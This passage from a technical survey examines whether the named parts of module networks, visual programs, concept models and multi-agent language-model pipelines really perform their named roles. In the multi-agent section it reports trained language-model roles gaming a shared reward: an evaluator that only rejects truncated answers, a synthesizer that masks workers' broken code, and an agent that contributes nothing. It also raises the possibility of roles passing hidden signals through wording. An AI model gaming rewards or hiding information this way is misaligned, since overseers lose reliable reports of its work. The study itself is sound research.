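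Graph-count, which Zhang and colleagues designed in 2018, is a compromise. It treats the boxes as nodes in a graph and learns to merge those that overlap and ignore those with low probabilities. It has fewer than 300 weights. It receives no image features, so it can't recognise objects such as dogs.

The last two columns of this table give the share of selected boxes that were right and the share of annotated boxes that the modules found. Both columns pool all the boxes in the test.

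| Design of "count" | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 | Selected boxes that were right | Annotated boxes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 7% | 29% |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 25% | 18% |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 20% | 22% |

The simpler designs more than doubled the faithfulness score and lowered accuracy by two or three points. In the pooled figures, all of the improvement comes from selecting fewer wrong boxes, since the modules also selected fewer of the right ones. This makes sense because a box around the sofa raises the dog count and makes the answer worse with Sum-count, but does no harm with Layer-count if "count" has learned to discount sofas.

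### Hiding the rest of the sentence

Even with a simpler counter, the "find" module could still return only the black dogs whenever the sentence contains "black", because the vector for "dogs" carries information from the whole sentence. Subramanian and colleagues therefore zeroed out the words a module was not supposed to use, so that the input to find[dogs] came from "dogs" alone. The new version selected the llamas in the photograph where "find" had previously selected nothing.

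With Graph-count, this raised the faithfulness score from 0.28 to 0.33, mainly because the modules found more of the annotated boxes. Accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.3%, perhaps partly because some words need their context. A module that receives only "mouse", for example, cannot distinguish the animal from the computer device.

### Labels from another dataset

The most direct remedy is to train modules on the outputs they should produce. NLVR2 has no labels for these outputs, so Subramanian and colleagues took them from the annotated photographs of GQA. They chose questions that need only "find" and "filter", such as "Are there any red cars?". A proposed box was a positive example if its intersection over union with an annotated object was above 0.75, and a negative one if it was below 0.25. They first trained the network on these labels and the GQA answers, then on NLVR2 with only answers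 and programs.

All four networks in this table use Graph-count:

| Network | Accuracy | Overall F1 | find | filter | with-relation | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other remedy | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Context hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Pretrained on GQA | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

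Pretraining alone did not reduce accuracy. The two remedies together added 0.19, more than the sum of the 0.05 and 0.08 that they added separately. A possible but untested explanation is that pretraining gives "find" the right function, and hiding the context makes it harder for later training to change that function.

The best score, 0.47, is about four times the original network's, but accuracy is 2.5 points lower and the score is still far below the attainable 0.89. When the boxes are pooled, only 34% of the boxes the modules selected were right, and the modules found 43% of the annotated boxes. Some of the errors were near misses, and the average score rises to 0.62 if these don't count against precision. "Relocate", which the GQA questions didn't use, gained little. Its average of 0.21 is lower than the 0.27 it had with Layer-count, although its score is higher than with Layer-count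 when the boxes are pooled.

### Passing only attention maps

Another approach is to limit what modules can pass to one another. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) keeps the program generator of Johnson and colleagues but replaces the generic modules, whose outputs were too large to view. Every new module that selects objects passes on a map with a single number between 0 and 1 for each position in the image. The next module has to use this map because it multiplies the image features by it. The "and" module takes the smaller of two values and the "or" module takes the larger, so neither needs training.

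The first version, trained on annotated programs, answered 98.7% of CLEVR questions correctly. To measure how readable its maps were, Mascharka and colleagues checked how often the centre of an attended region fell on the right object in modules that look for a property, such as "red" or "cube". Recall was 0.86, but precision was 0.41 because the maps also showed faint attention on the empty background. Precision was 0.95 when only attention on objects was counted.

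The background contained nothing for the later modules to use, so attention to it didn't affect the answers and training didn't remove it. A small penalty on the total attention raised precision to 0.90 and recall to 0.92, while accuracy fell to 98.5%. The maps also showed that a 14-by-14 grid was too coarse to separate neighbouring objects. With a 28-by-28 grid, precision reached 0.98, recall 0.99 and accuracy 99.1%.

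So on CLEVR, making the maps readable did not reduce accuracy. But the test scenes had the same mix of colours and shapes as the training data, and a module can produce a clear map of the wrong thing. Mascharka and colleagues also trained the network on the restricted colours of CoGenT. Accuracy was 98.8% on familiar combinations and 75.4% when cubes and cylinders swapped colours. The "cube" module missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. Overall, the network identified the right shape 90% of the time for familiar combinations and 22% of the time for new ones. The accuracy of its colour modules fell much less, from 91% to 84%.

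The maps made this error easy to see but did not prevent it. Correcting it took 3,000 more images and 30,000 questions with the new combinations. The measure also leaves out the modules that name a colour or compare two objects, because their outputs are not maps.

### Hints and labels for text modules

Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, designed most of the modules in the DROP network that Subramanian and colleagues later tested. For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", the program is:

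relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))

"Filter" should keep the field goals from the second quarter. "Find-num" should link each field goal to a number so that the network can compare their lengths, and "relocate" should move from the longest one to the kicker.

In early experiments, "find-num" often linked an event to a number in a distant part of the passage. Gupta and colleagues added a training loss that needs no labels and only expresses the idea that related things usually stand close together:

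H = −Σᵢ log Σⱼ A(i, j), where j runs over the numbers within 10 words of word i

Here A(i, j) is the probability that the module links word i to number j. A word with only 0.2 of its probability on nearby numbers adds 1.61 to the loss, while a word with 0.9 adds 0.11. Similar terms apply to dates and to "relocate". Adding this loss raised answer F1 from 57.3 to 73.1 for a version with a recurrent encoder. A version built on the language model BERT failed to train without it.

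They also used a simple rule to label the outputs of "find-num" and "find-date" for 1,000 of the 20,000 training questions. For a question about the longest touchdown, the rule found every "touchdown" in the passage and took the number nearest each one as its length. The labels added only about one point to the answer F1.

Their effect on faithfulness was much larger. When Subramanian and colleagues added such labels to their text network, the cross-entropy fell from 11.2 to 6.5. The answer F1 rose only from 65.3 to 65.7, so answer scores alone would not have shown how much the labels helped. This was their best text result. "Find" improved from 13.7 to 7.6 without any labels of its own, probably because "find-num" can return the lengths of all the touchdowns only if "find" has marked them all.

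On a question with three gold spans, a score of 6.5 still means that the module typically gives each span a probability of only about 0.11, compared with 0.33 from a perfect module. The score for "filter" remained at 10.7.

### Removing the bypass

Some versions of the text network had an "extract-answer" module, which predicts the answer directly from the encoded passage. It helps with questions that the named modules can't express, but whenever the parser selects it, the named modules get no training and the encoder learns to do the reasoning internally. When Subramanian and colleagues removed it from a network trained without program labels, the cross-entropy improved from 9.5 to 6.9, but the answer F1 fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

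Without a bypass, though, a question that the modules can't express can also damage them. "Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes?" requires a separate count for each player, and the 2019 network had no module for that. Gupta and colleagues explain that training on such a question pushes the available modules to produce the right name anyway, which makes them worse at their intended functions, so they used only about a quarter of DROP. On that part, their network scored 77.4, and MTMSN, a network without named modules, scored 76.5. On the complete validation data, a version that could also add and subtract scored 65.4, and MTMSN scored 72.8.

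A missing module can have a similar effect. Without "find-max-num", the program for the longest touchdown shrinks to find[touchdown], and "find" has to pick out the longest one itself. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by removing the sorting and comparison modules, and report that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4" (lower is better). The network scored 6.5 with labels for module outputs and 11.2 without them, and they don't say which of these scores they are comparing with. If the reduced network also had those labels, the experiment supports their claim that each operation needs its own module. If it didn't, removing the modules made the network more faithful. The reduced network's answer F1 of 63.8 doesn't show which comparison is right, because it is slightly below the F1 of both other networks.

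### Comparing the same step in two questions

Labels for module outputs aren't always available, but many questions share a step, such as find[field goals] in the questions about the longest field goal and the number of field goals. In their 2021 paper on paired examples, Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the shared step's two outputs, P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

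KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a passage has three field goals. If "find" gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for one question and one third each for the other, the penalty is about 3.0. The penalty is 0 whenever the outputs match, even if both are wrong.

Some pairs were already in DROP. The researchers made others from templates, such as "What were the field goals?", or with a language model. These new questions needed no answers, because the penalty compares only the intermediate outputs. With all the pairs, the cross-entropy fell from 46.3 to 13.0 (on a different scale from the 6.5 above) and the answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5. The template questions helped the answers most, raising the F1 to 72.3 on their own.

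The choice of pairs matters a great deal, as an experiment with only three types of question shows:

| Types of question with pairs | F1 on maximums and minimums | F1 on counts | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Maximum and minimum | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Maximum and count | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

If the paired questions asked only for maximums and counts, "find" could satisfy the penalty by returning the longest field goal every time. Questions about the shortest field goal make that solution much less useful. The method therefore works for the same reason that varied questions help in the theory of reasoning shortcuts, but it also stops "find" from behaving differently in each question. The method still depends on knowing which steps are the same, and here every training question had an annotated program.

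### Operators that people write

Designers can avoid the problem for operations such as "filter" and "count" by not training them. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) did this for CLEVR in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, where ordinary Python functions run the program on the list of objects that a network has extracted from the image. "Count" returns the length of a list, whatever the training data contain.

The system answered 99.8% of the questions correctly. It needed only 270 annotated programs, but also 4,000 images with every object labelled. Its programs were more accurate as well. With 500 annotated programs, 88% of those it produced were right, while the system of Johnson and colleagues recovered only half with 9,000. Yi and colleagues found that the older system tended to write a long, wrong program that led to the right answer. (Their own executor has one odd feature. If two steps of a program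 don't fit together, it raises an error and picks a random answer.)

On CoGenT, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9% when the colours were swapped, a bigger drop than for the learned modules of Mascharka and colleagues. The network that lists the objects had learned to recognise shapes by their colour. Fixed operators had moved the problem from the modules into perception. But because the parts were separate, the problem was easy to locate and correct. Yi and colleagues trained the shape recogniser on greyscale images, and accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4% without any examples of them.

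The use of 4,000 labelled images leaves open whether fixed operators can work when the concepts are learned from answers alone. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system trained without labels for programs, colours or shapes, though its object detector had learned from annotated boxes. The system represents a concept such as "cube" as a learned vector, and the closer an object's shape vector is to it, the higher the probability that the object is a cube. The fixed operators work with these probabilities, so backpropagation can adjust the concepts when an answer is wrong.

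Mao and colleagues' system reached 98.9% on CLEVR with a tenth of the usual training images, classified object properties with about 99% accuracy, and recovered more than 99.9% of the programs. Training began with questions about single objects, such as "What's the color of the cylinder?", in scenes with at most three objects, and later moved to relations and longer questions. Mao and colleagues call this curriculum essential. Its importance fits the theory of shortcuts, because a short question leaves fewer ways for a wrong concept to give a right answer. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, from 2025, still presents the curriculum as what makes the approach possible without annotations.

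These successes come mostly from rendered scenes with a small, known vocabulary. When trained directly on the restricted colours of CoGenT, this system also confused shape with colour. It did well on the swapped colours (98.9%) only when the researchers first trained the parts that extract attributes and then froze them. On photographs, it used an outside parser to produce the programs and was about as accurate as networks without explicit steps.

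### One labelled example per concept

If fixed operators leave only the concepts open, a few labelled examples may be enough to settle them. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used what are known as prototypes. A network maps every image to a point z, and the prototype m_c of a concept c is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The probability that a new image shows concept c depends on its distance from each prototype:

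p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²), summing over all the concepts c′

If two concepts are at squared distances of 1 and 4, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.95. The labelled examples therefore directly influence every prediction.

One test used pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum, plus one labelled image of each digit. Prototypes raised the concept F1 of DeepProbLog, an existing system that combines neural classifiers with logical rules, from 4% to 96%. On drawings of coloured shapes, they raised it from 25% to 94%. But pretraining an ordinary classifier on the same labelled drawings and altered copies of them gave 91%, so the labels accounted for most of that gain. The same pretraining gave only 55% on the digits.

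How the labels are spread across concepts also matters. Labelling every 4 and 9 but no other digit left DeepProbLog's concept F1 at 1%. On the drawings, concept F1 fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no example, and to 42% when two had none.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a search. For two digits that add up to 10, the system searches pairs such as 1 and 9 or 2 and 8, scores each by how well it matches the prototypes, and trains towards the best matches. It identified 96.4% of the digits correctly, compared with 27.3% for an earlier search method without prototypes. Galván-López and colleagues also reran a version of the 2025 method. It averaged 85.4% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points, because some runs still learned shortcuts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for that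 version, with a standard deviation of one point, so a single example per digit may be less dependable than their results suggested.

Real scenes are much harder. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 driving images with 21 yes-or-no concepts each, the concept F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with standard deviations of about 0.14. The method also requires a fixed list of concepts. Ten examples are enough for the ten digits, but NLVR2 would need examples of dogs, barbells, safety pins and everything else its sentences mention.

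### Do faithful modules generalize better?

Designers might accept these drawbacks more readily if faithful modules also handled new questions better. In principle they should, because a module that performs only its own step is useful in any program.

On text, the evidence supports the idea that keeping modules to their roles helps a network answer new kinds of questions. Subramanian and colleagues trained their network on questions that need "maximum" and "greater than" and tested it on questions that need "minimum" and "less than", with gold programs throughout. Labels for module outputs raised the answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. The labels also taught the network more about which numbers belong to which events, so greater faithfulness may not account for the whole gain. The paired questions of Gupta and colleagues also raised F1 on two sets of program types that were absent from training,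 from 42.1 to 54.7 and from 59.7 to 71.5, again with gold programs.

On photographs, the more faithful networks did not generalize better, despite the hope that they would. Subramanian and colleagues tested three of their networks on programs longer than those in training, programs with more "filter" steps, and programs that combined "filter" with "with-relation", a combination absent from training. The least faithful network, the one with Layer-count, tended to generalize best.

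The kind of test may explain the difference. A "find" that has learned to return only the longest field goal is almost certain to fail when the question is about the shortest. A longer program about dogs may not expose a bad "find", because a flexible "count" can still compensate for its errors. The photograph networks were also far from faithful even at their best, so we can't tell from these tests how a network with reliable modules would have done.

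CLEVR allows a comparison between systems whose parts mostly did the work they were named for. Mao and colleagues trained several systems on short programs and scenes with fewer than six objects, then tested them on longer programs and scenes with more objects. They fixed the question parser beforehand, so any errors had to come from execution. Their own system, which has fixed operators, scored 98.8%, almost the same as on questions like those in training. Mascharka and colleagues' network, which produces readable maps, fell from 98.8% to 91.9%.

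## Do present systems built from named parts have the same problem?

Many current systems start where the remedies for module networks were trying to arrive, because their parts had jobs before anyone connected them. A detector that learned from annotated boxes finds dogs because people marked the dogs, and no later "count" step had a chance to teach it anything else. Whether the parts still do those jobs in the finished system depends on conditions that the older experiments identified. A developer can check them with four questions:

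1. Did the parts learn only from final answers?
2. Does a part receive more information than its task needs?
3. Is there a bypass?
4. Has anyone scored the intermediate outputs?

These questions apply to at least four kinds of current system. In a visual program, a language model writes code that calls ready-made vision models. A concept-based model predicts named concepts, such as "red wing", and computes a label from them. A role pipeline gives language models jobs such as "generator" and "evaluator". A network of routed experts sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, which people often describe as specialists.

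| Design | Only final answers? | More information than needed? | Bypass? | Outputs scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual programs | usually not, but some get further training that way | less than in module networks, because cropping hides much of the picture | yes, if the system falls back on a general model | the programs, in a sample of 100 |
| Concept-based models | yes, unless someone labels the concepts | yes | possible, through the exact probabilities | yes, where the data include concept labels |
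| Jointly trained roles | yes, on top of general training | yes, often the whole problem | yes | yes |
| Routed experts | yes | yes | yes, built in | no named output to score |

### Programs that call ready-made models

*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system called VisProg answers the question "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of ..." The program locates the laptop and the chair, crops the picture around each, asks a question-answering model whether each one is plastic, and joins the two answers with "or". *Visual Programming* (2023), which introduced VisProg, says the system provides an "interpretable rationale" for each answer. *ViperGPT* (2023) describes a similar system as interpretable because "all the steps are explicit as code function calls" and anyone can inspect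 the intermediate values.

These systems have a better claim to that description than the module networks of 2015. People wrote the code for "crop" and "or", so training can't change what those steps do. The detector and the question-answering model were trained separately, on data for their own tasks. Cropping also limits what a model receives, as hiding the rest of the sentence did for "find". The model that judges the chair doesn't receive the laptop unless the two overlap in the image.

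But a part whose function is fixed in advance may still not do what the program requires. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024) points out that a detector may easily find a "white mug" but struggle with a "microwaveable mug". A model that can answer "is the car blue?" may fail on "is the car not blue?". These are ordinary mistakes, visible in the intermediate values. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports the same pattern in ViperGPT. The programs GPT-4o wrote were correct, but each began by calling a detector, whose errors carried through to the answer.

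Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ViUniT*, found that 33% of the programs that produced right answers were themselves incorrect. They manually checked 100 programs written for GQA questions by CodeLlama-7B, a fairly small open model, so the margin of error is about nine points either way. About 70% of the incorrect programs needed major rewriting. The preprint, *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (2024), at one point gives 33% as the share that were correct, but its other figures are consistent only if 33% were incorrect.

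Wan and colleagues, by contrast, found very few program errors. They used a stronger program writer, DeepSeek-V3, and classified the causes of wrong answers. Panagopoulou and colleagues examined right answers, where a bad program doesn't lower the score. So the two findings don't conflict, and the result from Wan and colleagues can't show that bad programs have stopped producing right answers.

Panagopoulou and colleagues generate new pictures to catch such programs. A language model writes a description and an expected answer, for example "a metal laptop beside a plastic chair" and "yes", and an image generator draws the scene. A program that checks only the laptop returns "no" and fails. The altered tables for semantic parsers use the same idea, but with crowd workers instead of models. Using the tests to choose, reject or rewrite programs reduced the number that were right for the wrong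 reasons by 40%. If that reduction applied to the 33% rate, about one right answer in five would still come from a wrong program. A failed test also doesn't identify the cause, because the picture may not match its description or the detector may have missed the chair.

Some visual programs also have a bypass, a general vision-language model that the system falls back on. *PropTest* (2024) notes that a generated program is useful only if it is right more often than this model. When the fallback supplies the answer, the program does not explain it. Designers have a good reason to keep the fallback, because answering directly can be more accurate. In Wan and colleagues' tests on GQA, the model InternVL1.5 scored 63.2% when it answered questions directly and 56.3% when it answered sub-questions inside VisProg.

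### When ready-made parts go back to training on answers

Developers can raise the accuracy of a visual program by training its vision models further, and the cheapest labels for this are the final answers. That brings back the old conditions. Ordinary VisProg doesn't allow such training, because each step passes on only its top choice and backpropagation can't get past it. Wan and colleagues pass on probabilities instead. If the detector gives box k a probability of d(k), and the question-answering model gives reply r a probability of q(r | k) when it receives that box, then:

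p(r) = Σ q(r | k) d(k), summing over the boxes

The program's "or" becomes arithmetic as well. If a is the probability that the laptop is plastic and b the probability that the chair is:

p(yes) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the laptop is plastic, the chair is wooden, and the model starts with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The right answer is "yes", but p(yes) is only 0.37. Its derivative is 1 − b = 0.9 with respect to a, and 1 − a = 0.7 with respect to b. So training correctly pushes the model to call the laptop plastic, but a reasoning shortcut can begin because training also pushes it almost as hard to call the wooden chair plastic.

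Training on other questions can counteract this problem, and the order of training helps. Wan and colleagues begin with programs that call a vision model only once, then move to programs with two, three and four calls. When a program calls the question-answering model just once, the final answer is in effect a label for that call. Training in this order raised accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2. Without the ordering, accuracy on GQA reached 53.3%.

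Wan and colleagues had no labels for the sub-answers, so they could not directly score whether the question-answering model kept its function. They examined 100 examples from each of three datasets by hand and found that vision errors had fallen by 6, 7 and 24 percentage points. But that count includes only errors that caused wrong final answers, so it excludes any case where the model now calls the wooden chair plastic and the final answer is still right.

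Wan and colleagues deliberately damaged half of the training programs by swapping their inputs or modules, and accuracy on GQA still rose by 2.6 points, to 53.6%. They present this as robustness, which is fair, since the undamaged half could have produced the gain. But a developer who saw only the gain could not tell that half the programs had contained the wrong sub-questions.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the parts stayed useful. After training on GQA inside VisProg, InternVL1.5 gained 4.1 points on Open Images, a dataset it had not trained on, compared with 1.7 points after ordinary training on whole questions. A part that had adapted only to GQA's programs should not have transferred so well. But as with the longer layouts in SHAPES, this is stronger evidence that the parts can be reused than that they do what their names say.

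*VisualCoding* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which uses labelled examples to choose and revise a program but never gives the program the labels. During this stage, the system checks sub-steps and intermediate images to find failed computations. It then freezes the program and uses its answer only on inputs that pass validity and scope checks.

### Concepts with names and a label at the end

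Concept-based models are meant to be interpretable in much the same way as module networks. One stage turns the input into concepts that a person can read, and a second, simple stage computes the label from them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory of reasoning shortcuts, which had assumed fixed rules, to models that also learn the second stage.

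In their example, a model receives two handwritten digits and has to decide whether the sum is odd. The training set leaves out every pair in which an even digit comes before an odd one. The model can then reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and subtract the second from the first:

| Digits | Learned concepts | Difference | Is the sum odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 0, 0 | 0 | no |
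| 3, 5 | 1, 1 | 0 | no |
| 3, 8 | 1, 0 | 1 | yes |
| 8, 3 (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | yes |

On every training pair, a difference of 1 means "odd" and a difference of 0 means "even", so the model answers them all correctly without having learned the digits or addition, then fails on 8 and 3.

Learning the second stage greatly increases the number of ways to go wrong. For two binary digits under XOR, 16 mappings fitted the labels when the rule was fixed and the extractor received both digits at once. Now suppose the rule is open too, and assigns the label 1 to n of the four possible concept pairs. Each of the two inputs with label 1 can go to any of those n pairs, and each of the two with label 0 to any of the other 4 − n, which gives n²(4 − n)² mappings. Adding these up over all the possible rules gives:

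4 × 9 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 9 = 168

Bortolotti and colleagues would accept eight of the 168 as having the intended meaning, because they allow a model to reorder or relabel its concepts as long as the second stage undoes the change. This is reasonable for them because they treat learned concepts as anonymous until someone matches them to annotations. Someone who trusts the names printed beside the concepts needs a stricter standard, that every concept has the value its name suggests, and only one of the eight meets it.

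The simplest solution is to label the concepts during training, as is done for some concept-based models. Because those labels are expensive, other developers take labels from a large pretrained model, which may be unreliable, or let the model learn its own concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues report that without good labels, existing methods often failed to recover the right concepts and rules, even when several remedies were combined, and that the second stage tended to learn rules much simpler than the true ones.

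Even when the concepts are good, the second stage can bypass them, because it often receives probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a bird classifier gives "red wing" a probability of 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for another. A reader would take both numbers to mean "red", but the second stage could use the difference to tell the species apart. A developer can test for this by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 and measuring how much accuracy falls.

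### Language-model roles that train together

Outputs in words are easier to check than attention maps. If a maths problem has a known answer, a script can score an evaluator's verdict without anyone drawing boxes. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each role's output this way in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*

In one of their pipelines, a generator writes a solution and an evaluator returns a verdict and a critique. Any verdict other than "correct" sends the solution back, and the generator gets up to three attempts of at most 5,120 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Reinforcement learning rewards both roles if the final answer is right, whichever of them deserves the credit. This table follows the version with 4 billion parameters and separate trainable weights for each role, on 1,412 problems:

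| | Before training | Step 90 | Step 180 | Step 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 48% | 64% | 74% | 75% |
| Right first attempts | 47% | 58% | 49% | 40% |
| First attempts cut off by the length limit | 4% | 26% | 49% | 60% |
| Finished wrong solutions that the evaluator rejected | 67% of 692 | 15% of 227 | 5% of 37 | 1 of 11 |

The system improved a great deal while the evaluator got worse at evaluating. The evaluator learned to send back solutions that had run out of space. At step 220 it rejected nearly all of these, and 60% of them ended in a right answer. Checking finished solutions had never helped much. Before training, the loop corrected 41 finished wrong solutions but also turned 37 right solutions into wrong ones.

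Eleven cases are too few to establish a rate, but the rejection rate had already fallen to 15% when there were still 227 cases. The generator was also changing, so the remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot. Training doesn't always explain a low rejection rate, since the evaluator with 1.7 billion parameters rejected only 22 of 987 finished wrong solutions before any training.

Zeng and colleagues then replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that tries again whenever an attempt gets cut off. With the largest model, accuracy was 74.9% using this rule and 75.2% using the trained evaluator. A length check therefore did about as well as the evaluator, although a reader of the pipeline diagram would think a second model had checked the mathematics.

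In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 34.3%. The loop corrected 408 wrong first attempts, but in 344 of those cases the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did, so it was solving the problem itself instead of just critiquing the generator's attempt. It could do this because every role here is a general language model that can attempt the whole problem, whereas an old "find" module could at most do some of its neighbour's work.

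So readable text can carry more than its label suggests. In this case it did so openly. A role could also pass information through small choices of wording that no reader would notice, and grading the stated answers wouldn't detect that. One control does limit how much the messages could have mattered. Zeng and colleagues kept the fixed retry rule and compared two versions, one that passed on the evaluator's text and one that sent a standard message:

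| Model size | Evaluator's text | Standard message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.4% | 34.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 57.9% | 60.4% |
| 4 billion | 74.7% | 74.9% |

Whatever the critiques contained, they helped only the smallest model.

Other roles also stopped doing what their names describe. A "synthesizer" was meant to combine three workers' solutions into a final answer. After training, 41% of its outputs in the largest model were bare answers, and nearly all of those repeated the workers' most common answer. In another 16% of episodes it gave the right answer when no worker had, so it must have been solving those problems itself or repairing the workers' attempts. In one coding run, the workers stopped closing their code blocks, which made their programs invalid. The synthesizer closed its block, so the final answer passed and the reward never penalised the workers.

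The shared reward makes such habits likely. On the maths problems, between 25% and 36% of the rewarded outputs from the roles that write solutions were wrong. *Maestro* (2025) argues more generally that a reward for the whole team can't separate the quality of the reasoning from the correctness of the decision. But these results come from single training runs on small models from one family, without tools, and larger systems may behave differently.

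*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which one agent plans and another calculates. After training on final answers, the calculating agent often just copied or summarised the plan, or returned nothing. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to everything an agent had written in one turn and recorded how much the predictions for the next turn changed. The calculating agent's influence fell towards zero during training, while the planner's grew.

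Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to the training objective, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation earn the same reward, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. This favours short conversations, and an agent that contributes nothing keeps them short. They removed the division, rewarded influence directly, and let the calculating agent discard its earlier work. Both agents' influence then rose, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 58.4%, compared with 52.0% for the original pair and 55.1% for a single model trained alone. But influence doesn't show that an agent is doing its assigned job, because a calculating agent that ignored the plan and wrote its own would also have plenty of influence.

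### Routed experts

Many large language models contain layers of routed experts, a design also known as a mixture of experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and picks a few. If x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) the router's weight for it, the layer returns roughly:

x + Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summing over the chosen experts

The experts learn with the rest of the network from its final predictions, and nobody labels what each should return. Each receives the token's full vector, which already contains information from the surrounding text. The x at the front of the formula bypasses the experts. Designers often add a training term that spreads tokens evenly across the experts, but the experts can be used evenly without dividing the work in a meaningful way.

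On the first three questions, routed experts are in much the same position as the old modules. The fourth question has no direct counterpart, because an expert returns a vector and has no name that specifies in advance what that vector should be. People usually call an expert "the punctuation expert" because the router sends it a lot of punctuation, but this only describes how the router behaves. To support the name, a researcher would have to predict what happens when the expert is removed, for example that the model makes many more mistakes with commas and hardly any more elsewhere.

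In the earlier experiments on small networks, parts specialised only under extreme separation, which is a reason to doubt such names. But they didn't test the experts in a large language model, so the names of those experts remain unproven until someone runs that kind of test.

### An audit of one visual program

Suppose a developer has trained a VisProg-style system on final answers and wants to know whether its steps still explain those answers. The example question is again whether there is a laptop or a chair made of plastic, and the numbers below are invented.

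She begins with the program. *PropTest* generates cheap checks for this stage, such as whether the code returns the right type of answer. Four pictures then test the logic:

| Picture | Right answer | A program that checks only the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| plastic laptop, wooden chair | yes | yes |
| metal laptop, plastic chair | yes | no |
| metal laptop, wooden chair | no | no |
| plastic laptop, plastic chair | yes | yes |

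The faulty program passes three of the four, so a test set without the second picture would miss the fault.

Next she scores the sub-answers. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) treats a program's intermediate variables as reasoning steps to evaluate, and she can do the same with human labels. She collects 200 crops of objects that aren't plastic and tests the versions of the question-answering model from before and after training on answers. The earlier version wrongly labels 20 of them plastic, and the later one 50. The increase is far too large to be chance, but final accuracy may well have risen anyway, because extra yeses can raise accuracy on "or" questions. She also needs crops of plastic objects, since a model that never answers "yes" would get a perfect score on the first set.

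To find out whether the model uses the crop at all, she replaces the plastic chair with a wooden one and keeps the sub-question the same. The reply should change to "no". If it doesn't, the model may be answering from the words alone. She would learn nothing here by changing a sub-answer by hand, because "or" is ordinary code that computes the final answer from the sub-answers. In a role pipeline, that would be one of the most useful tests, because the next role could use, correct or ignore the altered result.

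Then she checks whether any answers bypassed the programs. If she finds in the log that the fallback model supplied 30 of every 100 answers, the programs can explain at most 70. She should also try removing steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing systems of several agents against strong baselines, with equal computing budgets, and without the collaborative structure. The same comparisons work here. Even if the box around the chair looks sensible, locating the chair contributed little to the answers if accuracy stays the same when the question-answering model receives the whole picture instead of the crop.

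Finally, she uses the same parts in a different program, for "Are the laptop and the chair both made of plastic?" If the model has learned to call wooden chairs plastic, this error raises its accuracy on "or" questions and lowers it on "and" questions. If accuracy on "and" questions has fallen, she can go back to the version before joint training, or add the labelled crops to the training data and repeat the audit with new crops.
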